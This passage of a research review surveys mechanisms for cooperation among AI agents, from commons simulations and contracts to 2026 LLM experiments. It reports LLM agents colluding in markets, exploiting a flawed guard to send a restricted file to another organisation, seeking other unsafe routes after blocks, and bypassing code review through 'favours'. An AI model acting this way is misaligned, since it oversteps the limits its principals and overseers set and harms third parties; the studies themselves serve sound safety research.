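In a harder setting, half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by accident. The table shows the effect of adding the other principles. The last column is the total that agents took over the whole run, out of a theoretical maximum of about 2,002 thousand units.

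| Principles in force | Depletion of the resource | Membership | Thousands of units taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, allocation and voting | Four fifths of runs before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | No expulsions | 765 |
| Monitoring added, with expulsion for a first offence | Very few runs | Far more than 50 members expelled | 1,000 |
| Graduated sanctions added | No runs | Many more members stayed | 1,537 |
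| Appeals added | Very few runs | More still stayed | 1,581 |

Strict enforcement saved the resource but expelled many members that had only made mistakes. Under graduated sanctions, the institution suspended offenders for five steps, then ten, then fifteen, before expelling them. Suspended agents could decide to comply more in future. The head granted an appeal if nobody had reported the agent in the previous 30 steps. Appeals spared some honest agents but let off some deliberate offenders, which made those offenders less likely to reform.

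Monitoring could also do more harm than the violations. Each check used 50 units of the resource, so checking a tenth of the 100 members used 500 units per step, about as much as would be lost if 50 dishonest members each took 10 units too many. When all members were honest, this rate of checking depleted the resource before step 150 in every run, while no run without checks depleted it. When half the members were dishonest and there were no accidents, every run without checks failed before step 160, but only 30% of runs with checks failed. Checking just 1% of members used only 50 units per step but caught too few offenders, and every run failed by about step 410. An institution therefore has to know roughly how honest its members are before it can choose how much to monitor, and Pitt and colleagues say it would need some way to learn this.

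Pitt and colleagues conclude that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but their experiments cannot establish this. They added the principles in only one order, so the results do not show, for instance, how well graduated sanctions would work without voting. The advantage of voting may also come from more frequent choices. When members did not vote, an outside body chose the allocation method by the same procedure, but only once every 50 steps. It might have done as well if it had chosen at every step.

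The range of possible violations was also narrow. Agents could take too much, but they could not bribe the monitor, join under two names or coordinate their votes, and the monitor never made a false report. Successful runs, however many there are, would not show that the institution could withstand any of these problems. A single failure is more informative because it refutes the claim that a rule always works under the simulated conditions.

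### Agents that learn incentives and contracts

The agents in these models change by inheritance or by fixed instructions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. In a social dilemma, agents that learn only from their own rewards usually learn to defect.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planning agent that watches two learners and raises or lowers each one's reward by up to 3 points. It aims to maximise the total payoff from the game itself. The planner works out how its adjustments will change what the learners do next. It cannot easily learn from the result of a single round, because the adjustments do not directly affect the total payoff.

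Each learner *i* has a number *θᵢ* that sets its probability of cooperating. After a round, it changes this number by

Δ*θᵢ* = *ηᵢ* ∇*ᵢ*(*Vᵢ* + *Vᵢᵖ*)

where *Vᵢ* is its expected payoff from the game, *Vᵢᵖ* is its expected payment from the planner, ∇*ᵢ* measures how their sum changes as *θᵢ* rises, and *ηᵢ* is the size of the step. The planner calculates these changes in advance and adjusts its payments to raise the total payoff that will follow from them.

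Baumann and colleagues tested the planner in three games that pay 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In chicken, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 2, so an agent does better by cooperating if the other defects. In the stag hunt, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0, so an agent does better by cooperating if the other cooperates too. Each learner started with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds. The table shows the average probability that both cooperated at the end.

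| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **With the planner** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **4,000 rounds after its removal** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The last row reflects the equilibria of each game. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so the planner only had to get the learners there. It is not an equilibrium in the other two games, where one or both agents went back to defecting. A temporary subsidy can therefore solve some dilemmas permanently, while others need an institution that stays in place. Such an institution may still be cheap. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first paid for cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to fining the few remaining defections, and its payments shrank towards zero.

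These results depend on what the planner knows. In the main experiments, it knew each learner's internal numbers and the exact expected payoffs. When it had to estimate the payoffs from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in chicken, and the planner's incentives were several times larger. Firms A and B would probably not show an outsider how their agents learn. Baumann and colleagues describe a way to infer this from the agents' actions, but leave testing it to future work. When their planner could only move points from one agent to the other, cooperation was 91% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 69% in the stag hunt.

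In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell replace the planner with contracts between the learning agents. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward among them based on what happens in the game, and the rule becomes binding if the others accept it. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the whole state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. This result is stronger than the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues, under which universal defection remained an equilibrium.

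With two agents, the difference comes from the order of moves. Suppose A offers B a contract for the standard dilemma, in which both would get 1 without an agreement. The contract sets a fine large enough to deter defection and requires B to pay A 0.99. If B accepts, it gets 1.01, slightly more than it would get by refusing. B has no reason to expect A to refuse, since A has already made the offer. The total is 4, the highest possible, but A gets 2.99 of it. Contracts can therefore remove the dilemma but still leave a conflict over who makes the offer.

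Christoffersen and colleagues also trained agents in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Learning to use contracts was difficult at first, because an agent that does not yet know how to act under a good contract may learn to reject it. They solved this by training agents to play under many contracts before training them to choose one. In these simulations, the program carries out every transfer, so no agent can refuse to pay. The designer also chooses what the contracts can refer to, which avoids some of the gaps in real contracts.

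### Agents that learn to enforce norms

Reputation also works differently when agents have to learn. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), one agent at a time, the donor, decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that another gains more. A social norm then determines whether the donor is labelled good or bad. Under "simple standing", the only bad act is refusing to help a good agent, which is close to the rule in the reputation theorem. Under "stern judging", helping a bad agent is also bad.

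The agents belong to two groups, and the norm may judge an act differently depending on whether the recipient is in the donor's own group. This gives 256 possible norms. Smit and Santos first calculated which strategies would be stable under each norm, and then let agents learn by reinforcement. Fair cooperation emerged among the learning agents under fewer norms than the stability analysis had suggested. When the benefit of helping was small, it emerged only if the population included some cooperative agents from the start. In the analysis, the smaller group could not sustain cooperation even among its own members if the larger group defected, but the larger group could do so if the smaller one defected. A norm that supports cooperation in theory may therefore fail because of how the agents learn or whom they meet.

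In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to enforce a norm. Their agents gathered berries, and one kind was poisonous. The harm came only after a delay, so agents had trouble learning which berry had caused it. In some versions, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it got a visible mark, and others could punish that agent. The punishment came soon after the act, so agents learned to avoid the poison better than without the taboo.

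In another version of the simulation, the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" led agents to punish harmless behaviour, but it raised their overall rewards. The extra violations gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. Agents learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce, so this practice also led them to comply with the useful taboo sooner. In an earlier version of the work, this benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning, which suggests that a silly rule helps most while agents are still learning to enforce. Similarly, in Axelrod's model, the norm was more stable when agents were more tempted to break it.

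This does not solve Axelrod's problem of who bears the burden of punishing, because the game rewarded agents for punishing those with a mark. The program also determined who had broken a taboo. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2023), Vinitsky and colleagues later removed the fixed taboos. Their agents learn which behaviour the others disapprove of by observing every punishment in the group. Norms then emerge without a designer specifying them, but the agents still have a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group, which software from an uncooperative builder would lack.

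### Rules that change while the system runs

In most of these simulations, the researchers choose the rules and the agents adapt to them. In norm synthesis, a program generates the rules. In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013), Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues apply this method to cars at a simulated junction. When two cars collide, their system, IRON, identifies what one of the cars could detect just before the collision and forbids driving on in that situation. A rule might be that a car must not advance when another is approaching from its left.

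IRON then keeps testing the rule. A rule is ineffective if cars that obey it still collide, and unnecessary if cars that break it rarely collide. The system drops rules that score badly on either test and merges similar ones into one general rule. It can detect that a rule is unnecessary only if some cars occasionally break it, so violations must remain possible.

*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) describes a program that changes the penalties for violating norms. The program records when agents obey or violate each norm and whether the system meets its objectives, such as smooth traffic. From these records it learns a Bayesian network, a model of how likely one event is given others. A higher sanction should help if the system usually meets its objectives when agents obey a norm and misses them when they do not, while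 a lower one should help if obedience makes the objectives harder to meet. The program also estimates the agents' preferences to predict how they will respond to a new sanction. In a traffic simulation, it quickly found the best revisions of the original norms.

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, object that such central revision has a single point of failure. In their alternative, called Cha, each agent develops its own norms. When an agent foresees a conflict that none of its norms covers, it creates a neutral rule that says it may take the action in question. It then tries both taking and avoiding the action, and updates its estimate of the value of each:

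new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × latest reward

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight recent experience gets. With *α* at 0.2, an old estimate of 10 and a latest reward of 0 give a new estimate of 8. Once one choice has a clearly higher value, the neutral rule becomes an obligation or a prohibition. If conditions change, so do the rewards, and the rule can weaken again. Newcomers receive the experience of existing agents with the same goals, so the norms can outlast the agents that developed them.

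A norm that prevents collisions can still be unfair, for instance if cars on a side road have to wait indefinitely for those on a busy one. Cha agents therefore compare their total costs when they meet. If the other agent's cost is higher by more than a set amount, an agent lowers the value it gives to going first, and it does this at each such encounter until it gives way. In simulations of a traffic junction, this improved both fairness and the total outcome. Mashayekhi and colleagues turned on this feature only after the norms had settled, because the system might otherwise never have become stable. They assume that agents know each other's costs and share their experience truthfully, but a self-interested agent could exaggerate how long it had waited so that others would give way.

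Strategic agents could mislead a central rule-maker as well. Suppose the shared service uses IRON's test for unnecessary rules. Firm A's agent could exceed the cap only at quiet times, when this does no harm. The records would contain only harmless violations, and the service might repeal the cap just before a busy period. The rule-maker also cannot propose a limit on anything its designer did not record, such as the amount of work in each request.

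### How deployment changes the conditions for rules

A rule-maker trained on past behaviour faces a problem that Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe for AI systems in general in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Developers usually train and test a system as if the world around it would stay the same after its release. But people, organisations and other AI systems respond to what the system does, which changes the conditions it was trained for. Trivedi and colleagues call a design that ignores this change "solipsistic".

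In the usual mathematical model of such training, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. This probability does not depend on the agent's overall strategy, *π*. Once others can observe the strategy and adapt to it, the probability does depend on *π* and is written *P_π*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The system's performance in training may then be a poor guide to its performance in use.

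Trivedi and colleagues argue that a single agent's optimisation undermines itself, because the more the agent exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change it. In their imagined example, set in 2027, rival booking agents learn to make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and other systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every system does its own task well, yet tables stay empty and hundreds of people cannot dine.

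A capable enough system might predict how others will adapt, as Baumann and colleagues' planner does successfully for two learners with one adjustable number each. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why prediction will not be enough at scale: a new system creates situations that are not in past data, others may respond to the prediction itself, and the number of possible combinations of behaviour grows too fast to model. They add that even an accurate prediction would not entitle one party to decide for everyone else, since people may reject rules they had no chance to contest.

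Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition will weed out uncooperative systems only if identifiable partners deal with each other repeatedly, defectors can be punished, and selection has enough time to work before serious damage occurs. AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and developers can retrain them or release them under another name. This matches the results on easily changed pseudonyms.

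The paper presents an argument without experiments, so it does not measure how fast others adapt or how much performance falls. It also says that the effect may stay small for weaker systems and that conventional methods can keep working in narrow domains. A fixed cap might last for years among three firms that share a service and rarely update their agents.

Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing systems against other agents that adapt to them, and judging the outcome for the whole group. The tester would have to specify how those agents learn, how far they try to anticipate each other, and what kind of stable outcome to look for. Trivedi and colleagues know of no existing test that meets all their requirements. A test of the shared service's cap could reward one agent for finding ways around it, retrain the other agents in response, and repeat this with different learning methods and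 capacities. It could reveal weaknesses that its designers had not thought of, but only ones that the simulated service allows. An agent cannot learn to get around the cap by opening a second account if the simulation has no accounts.

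## Experiments on written instructions and executable enforcement

The learning agents in these simulations had to discover a rule from rewards and punishments, whereas an LLM agent can read it. According to *NOMOS* (2026), developers of agents that make payments or change bookings usually put the written policy in the model's prompt and rely on the model to comply. Software outside the model can apply the policy instead. Several experiments from 2026 compare these approaches, with conflicting results on how much a written rule achieves.

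### A market with enforced rules

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published an experiment in which two LLM agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price fell as the two firms together made more of it. Economists call this a Cournot market. The agents could not talk to each other, but each saw the quantities, prices and profits of the last 30 rounds and kept notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

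Firms in such a market can collude without communicating by dividing the products between them. Suppose firm 1 makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, firm 2's costs are reversed, and each product's price is 100 minus its total output. In the equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 23 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 13 of the other, and earns about 722. If each instead makes 30 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each earns 900, and customers pay 70 a unit instead of about 63.

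The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in equilibrium. They measured specialisation by dividing the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products by the mean. In the example, this is about 0.27 in equilibrium and 1 if the firms divide the market completely. Complete division therefore exceeds the equilibrium value by a proportion of (1 − 0.27)/0.27, or about 2.7, and anything above 1.5 counts as tier 4, "severe" collusion.

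The agents ran under three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In the first, they had no rule. In the second, their prompts contained a written prohibition on coordinating output, dividing up products and restricting production, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, software enforced the rules.

The enforced rules were set out in a public "governance graph", a file listing the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm could move from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could also move back. A program called the Oracle checked each round's public data against fixed thresholds for signs of collusion, such as specialisation or both firms changing output in the same direction. Another program, the Controller, confirmed that the graph allowed the next move, applied the penalty and recorded it in a log. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a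 round's profit, with a minimum of 200, and a suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competitive behaviour. This was enforcement rather than regimentation, because the agents could still divide the market if they accepted the penalties.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean collusion tier** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
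| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six line-ups, of which three paired a model with its own copy and three mixed two models. The written prohibition did not reliably lower it. The mean fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

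The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

The design leaves open how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because no regime tested the fines separately from the notices that came with them. Under enforcement, each agent's prompt included a notice every round that gave both firms' statuses and advised the agent to diversify across products. The Oracle also monitored much the same quantities that determined the collusion tier. Two firms that each made both products but kept their output low could get a good score while customers still paid high prices. Total profit did fall by about 16%, but the fines may account for part of this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of what happens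 in real markets.

### Warnings and penalties in price competition

Penalties can reduce collusion between LLM agents even when the agents are not told about them. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices against each other for 300 rounds, then scored the final 50 on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With no regulation, the index averaged 0.57. A short warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties reduced it to 0.24. Another version replaced the warning with a penalty deducted from profits when prices stayed high. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the reason for them, and the index fell to 0.08.

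Adding a third seller, which set its prices at random around the old competitive level, was an even stronger remedy. Prices then fell below the new market's competitive level in every run. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from only one model and seven runs per condition.

The wording of the agents' main task also affected prices. The results above come from a prompt that told agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. A different prompt reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. With this prompt and no regulation, the index averaged −0.17, which means prices were slightly below the competitive level on average.

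*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a written instruction. Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents with long time horizons set prices 57% above the competitive level. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, they set prices 29% below that level, close to the cost of production, and gave up nearly all their profit. There were only five runs per condition, but the effect was the opposite of that in the Cournot market, where the written prohibition made the same model collude more.

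### Delegation between two principals

An agent can also break a rule by sending something to the wrong organisation. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from the POLIS research programme, tested this with a planning agent that works for one organisation, Alpha, and holds a restricted file. The agent can give a job to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. It may send the file to Beta only with approval or after an authorised procedure for removing sensitive content.

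Using Beta's specialist is worth 10 points without approval and 9 with it. The internal route is worth 10 points in the easiest version, and 8, 5 or 2 in the others. The agent can take up to six actions, so it can try something else if software blocks one.

Four models went through the same 96 scenarios under each of six regimes, for 384 episodes per regime. In two regimes, a program called a guard checked each action before it took effect.

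| Regime | Episodes with a violation | Episodes finished lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short instruction | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed instruction plus the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard reading an alterable permission record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard reading the original permission | 0 | 367 |

To counter likely excuses, the detailed instruction told the agent that an outside specialist's greater ability did not justify sending the file and that routine changes to the file did not lift the restriction. It also listed the lawful options. Also showing the agent the file's original permission did not improve the results, and seven violations occurred in that regime.

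The guard that read an alterable record failed because routine file processing could change the record while the original restriction still applied, so the guard allowed transfers it should have blocked. Abdullah X built in this weakness to find out whether models would use it, and it accounts for all 22 violations. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 and Mistral Small 4 committed four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. In an additional test on difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in a quarter of its episodes under this guard.

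Software enforcement is therefore only as reliable as the records it uses. The system in *NOMOS* turns written policies into automatic checks that take facts only from real tool results and users' messages, not from the model's own output. But if a policy contained a mistake, the system would still apply it exactly as written.

No violations occurred under either the detailed instruction or the better guard. Agents with the detailed instruction never attempted a forbidden transfer. In 51 episodes, agents under the better guard did attempt one, and the guard blocked every attempt. The agent then finished the job lawfully in 44 of those episodes and did not finish it in the other seven. The weaker guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 episodes, but the agent later broke the rule in eight of them.

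The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that after software blocks a direct violation, a model may find another unsafe way to do the task. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks before each action can raise the share of tasks completed by stopping mistakes that would have corrupted the system's records and made the task impossible to finish.

The guard was also less sensitive to how the tasks were worded. When Abdullah X described the same tasks in three different ways, agents with the detailed instruction broke the rule in 1.7% of episodes, while the better guard again allowed no violations. Even in the main test, however, a result of zero violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

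These results do not establish that a good instruction is better than a guard. Agents with the detailed instruction knew that routine changes left the restriction in place, but agents under the weaker guard were told only which record the guard checked. Abdullah X therefore compares whole regimes and does not attribute the difference to language or code alone. The study also did not test the full detailed instruction together with the better guard, a natural combination for a real system.

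Another important limit of the test is that one model made all the routing decisions in each episode, because the simulation completed the job as soon as a suitable specialist received it. The test therefore measures whether an agent respects a boundary between two principals, but provides little evidence about how several agents would respond to each other's strategies.

In another POLIS experiment, four agents acted separately, in a situation much like the shared service. They requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and software limited each request to 30. The agents knew this limit in one condition but not in another. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise their own principal's payoff, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, but seven were when it was visible. Among agents told to maximise the total payoff, the number rose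 from two to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to zero. The instruction therefore complemented the limit, which could impose a maximum but could not make agents request less when they needed less.

### Limits on actions and limits on requests

Some rules fail because they apply to the wrong step. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) studies pairs of agents that work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent owns some of the files, and software prevents it from editing the other's. If an agent needs a change to a file it does not own, it must ask a reviewer, who rejects changes that would break other teams' software.

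After two tasks, the reviewer stops responding. One agent then needs a change to a file that only the other agent, the file's owner, can edit. The owner has permission to make the change, but doing so for the other agent bypasses the review. Choudhury and colleagues call such an edit a favour. Neither agent is rewarded for helping the other.

Across four models, agents did such favours in 47% of tasks. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, but a safe alternative existed. About 44% of the favours in those tasks broke that software. Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, usually found the safe alternative.

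Choudhury and colleagues then tested two additional instructions on GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs of ten tasks for each condition. Without either instruction, agents did favours in 86% of tasks. The first instruction, a routing rule, was to request changes only from the reviewer. Agents stopped asking the owner directly, but the owner could still read their requests in a shared channel, and it volunteered to help in 61% of tasks. The second, an own-task rule, was not to make, approve or agree to any change that the agent's own task did not need. Agents given this rule did no favours.

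The own-task rule worked better because it applied to the agent that could make the change, while the routing rule restricted only the agent that wanted it. Both rules were written instructions, so this comparison concerns what a rule should cover and does not compare instructions with software. The experiment also illustrates a limit of software enforcement. The file permissions worked as designed but prevented none of the favours, because they enforced ownership and not review. A designer could enforce the own-task rule in software by giving each agent write access only to the files that its current task requires.

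Under the own-task rule, the agents that needed changes failed all their tasks because the reviewer was not responding and the owner would no longer help. In a separate test with the reviewer available throughout, there were again no favours, and the agents that needed changes completed 93% of their tasks. Keeping the lawful route open therefore prevented violations without stopping useful work.

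Agents could also learn to help more safely. Choudhury and colleagues ran a version in which every task carried a risk of harm to an absent team. Deducting points when that team's software broke reduced the harmful share of favours from 44% to 24%, but also made favours somewhat less common. Automatic reports on what had broken in the previous task and which change had caused it reduced the harmful share to 21%, while favours became more common. Since information alone can have as large an effect as a penalty, the notices in the Cournot market may have contributed much to its results.

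### Why the studies disagree about written rules

One likely reason is how much the agents gained by breaking the rule. In the delegation test, an agent could always get approval and receive 9 points instead of 10, so it lost at most one point by obeying. In the Cournot example, dividing the market raises each firm's profit by about a quarter in every round, and no lawful option is as profitable. The owners in the repository gained nothing from doing favours, so they had little reason to ignore an instruction to stop. When Choudhury and colleagues gave owners less time, the favours became less common, and with only four turns per task they disappeared without any new rule.

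Repetition may also weaken a written rule. Each delegation episode was a single short job, whereas the firms in the Cournot market played many rounds and kept notes on what had been profitable. A firm could end up specialising by repeating whatever had earned the most, without planning to collude.

But gains and repetition cannot be the whole explanation. The pricing agents also played repeatedly for profit, yet Garra's warning had a partial effect and Keppo and colleagues' instruction eliminated high prices.

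The wording of the rules also differed. In the delegation test, agents committed 27 violations under the short instruction and none under the detailed one. In the Cournot market, a prohibition that defined three kinds of forbidden conduct was not enough. It also told each agent to choose the quantities that would "maximise YOUR firm's profit", and an agent with one cheaper product might take this as a reason to specialise. The instructions that worked best in the delegation and repository tests named the exact act to avoid, and the delegation instruction also offered a lawful alternative. A pricing agent can easily avoid collusion by charging less, even if nobody tells it how. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that a single phrase naming the agent that would bear the loss after a group failure raised what it calls "targeted elimination" from 22% to 81%, although the payoffs were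 identical.

The models also responded differently to the same rule, as Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini did in the Cournot market. Many of the models in that market and the delegation test were small, inexpensive ones that newer models have since surpassed, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents. But the choice of model does not explain all the differences either, because GPT-5 Mini ignored a prohibition in one market and followed one in another.

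No experiment has varied these four factors separately. Two useful tests would be to run the Cournot market with the notices but no fines, and to repeat the delegation test with a much larger gain from breaking the rule.

Even an instruction that always worked would have no effect if it were left out of the agent's prompt. In these experiments the researchers wrote every agent's prompt, but independent firms write their own. Keppo and colleagues caution that a firm may have no incentive to tell its agent to avoid collusion, and that a regulator may be unable to verify that it has. Firm A could likewise remove an instruction to respect the cap on the shared service. The service's operator cannot see or control that prompt but can enforce the cap at its own server.

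## Experiments on contracts, mediators and reputation

In the experiments on written and enforced rules, the researchers chose the rules, but agents of independent principals may have to reach their own agreements or judge each other by past behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain cooperation in equilibrium. They also used their CoopEval benchmark to measure how much language models actually cooperate under each mechanism.

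### Four mechanisms compared

The agents played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. The third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that many points. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. If both name 4, either could get 5 by naming 3, and the same incentive to go lower continues until both name 2.

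In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything instead, it gets 20 and the first gets 0. The second agent does better by keeping the returns, so the first has no reason to invest, and each ends with 4.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every combination three times, making more than 50,000 decisions. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. The actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1, to make the models less likely to recognise a textbook game.

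Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, while under reputation they met new ones each round. In both cases, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw records of the last three rounds. The basic form of reputation showed a partner's own recent games. The extended form also showed the recent games of that partner's former partners, and of those agents' partners.

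Mediation and contracts began with a design stage, in which each agent proposed either a mediator's plan, such as "cooperate if both agents delegate, and defect if only one does", or a contract that set a payment for each action. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the program selected the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. Under mediation, each agent then decided whether to delegate to the mediator. Under contracts, each decided whether to sign, and the contract took effect only if everyone did.

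The table shows the average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Basic reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
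| **Extended reputation** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the share of cooperative choices. But in the trust game, an investment brings the pair a total of 20 even if the second agent keeps all of it, so exploitation can still produce a high score.

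Contracts beat mediation mainly in the public goods game, where 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. Mediators were harder to use with three players. Some of the proposed plans would not have made delegating worthwhile for everyone, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. The agents could vote for better proposals, which limited the harm from bad ones.

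The gains from contracts varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated without payments, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to it sometimes being "overly nice".

### When users switch to better-scoring models

These averages assume that all six models are equally common, but users may abandon a model that scores badly. Tewolde and colleagues imitated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At each step, its share changes according to

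new share ∝ old share × *e*^(0.1 × payoff)

where the payoff is the model's average score against the current population. The program then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If one model earns one point more than another, its share grows about 10.5% faster per step, so a lead that lasts 50 steps multiplies the ratio of their shares by almost 150. Payoffs change along the way, because a model that lives off weak opponents loses its income as they disappear.

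After 1,000 steps without a mechanism, the average score had fallen from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, had nearly died out. But the score rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with either mediation or contracts. The models that used these mechanisms well came to dominate the population because they earned more from each other than the occasional defectors earned from anyone. The researchers did not run the simulation for reputation, where partners change every round and no pairing has a payoff of its own.

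This is good evidence that defecting gave no advantage among these six models with a suitable mechanism in place. It is weaker evidence about open systems, where someone could add a seventh model built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of agents with special training or added software to future work.

Competition between models does not always improve results for their users. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's contract-bargaining example, each principal chooses a cheap model because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Each then gets a payoff of 3.90, although they would have got 3.91 and 4.23 if both had chosen the expensive model and neither had used a price-lookup tool.

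### Why reputation did so badly

In theory, reputation can support as much cooperation as contracts. One reason it supported less in the experiment is that agents had less information than the strongest version of the proof requires. That version needs complete records, so that agents can work out who is in good standing, but the agents saw only three rounds. A weaker version covers short records, using a strategy that defects against anyone whose visible record contains a defection. If some models defect often, agents following that strategy would soon defect against almost everyone.

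The models also failed to reward good behaviour. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, roughly as the theory requires, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent therefore had little reason to build a good record. All the models except the two versions of Gemini also defected at least half the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

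Tewolde suggests that agents can turn some mechanisms into a decision more easily than others. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator leaves only the choice of whether to delegate. Under reputation, agents have to interpret a record, and they had no way to agree on a norm for doing so. When a language model classified the agents' written reasoning, 58% of decisions under reputation showed uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other mechanism.

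Records did help the models, however, in an additional game, a stag hunt worth up to 5 points each, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Agents averaged 4.96 points with basic reputation and 4.89 with the extended form, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.33 with contracts. So they could coordinate when they had records and nothing to gain by defecting against a cooperative partner. Contracts helped less than reputation because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B handled them poorly.

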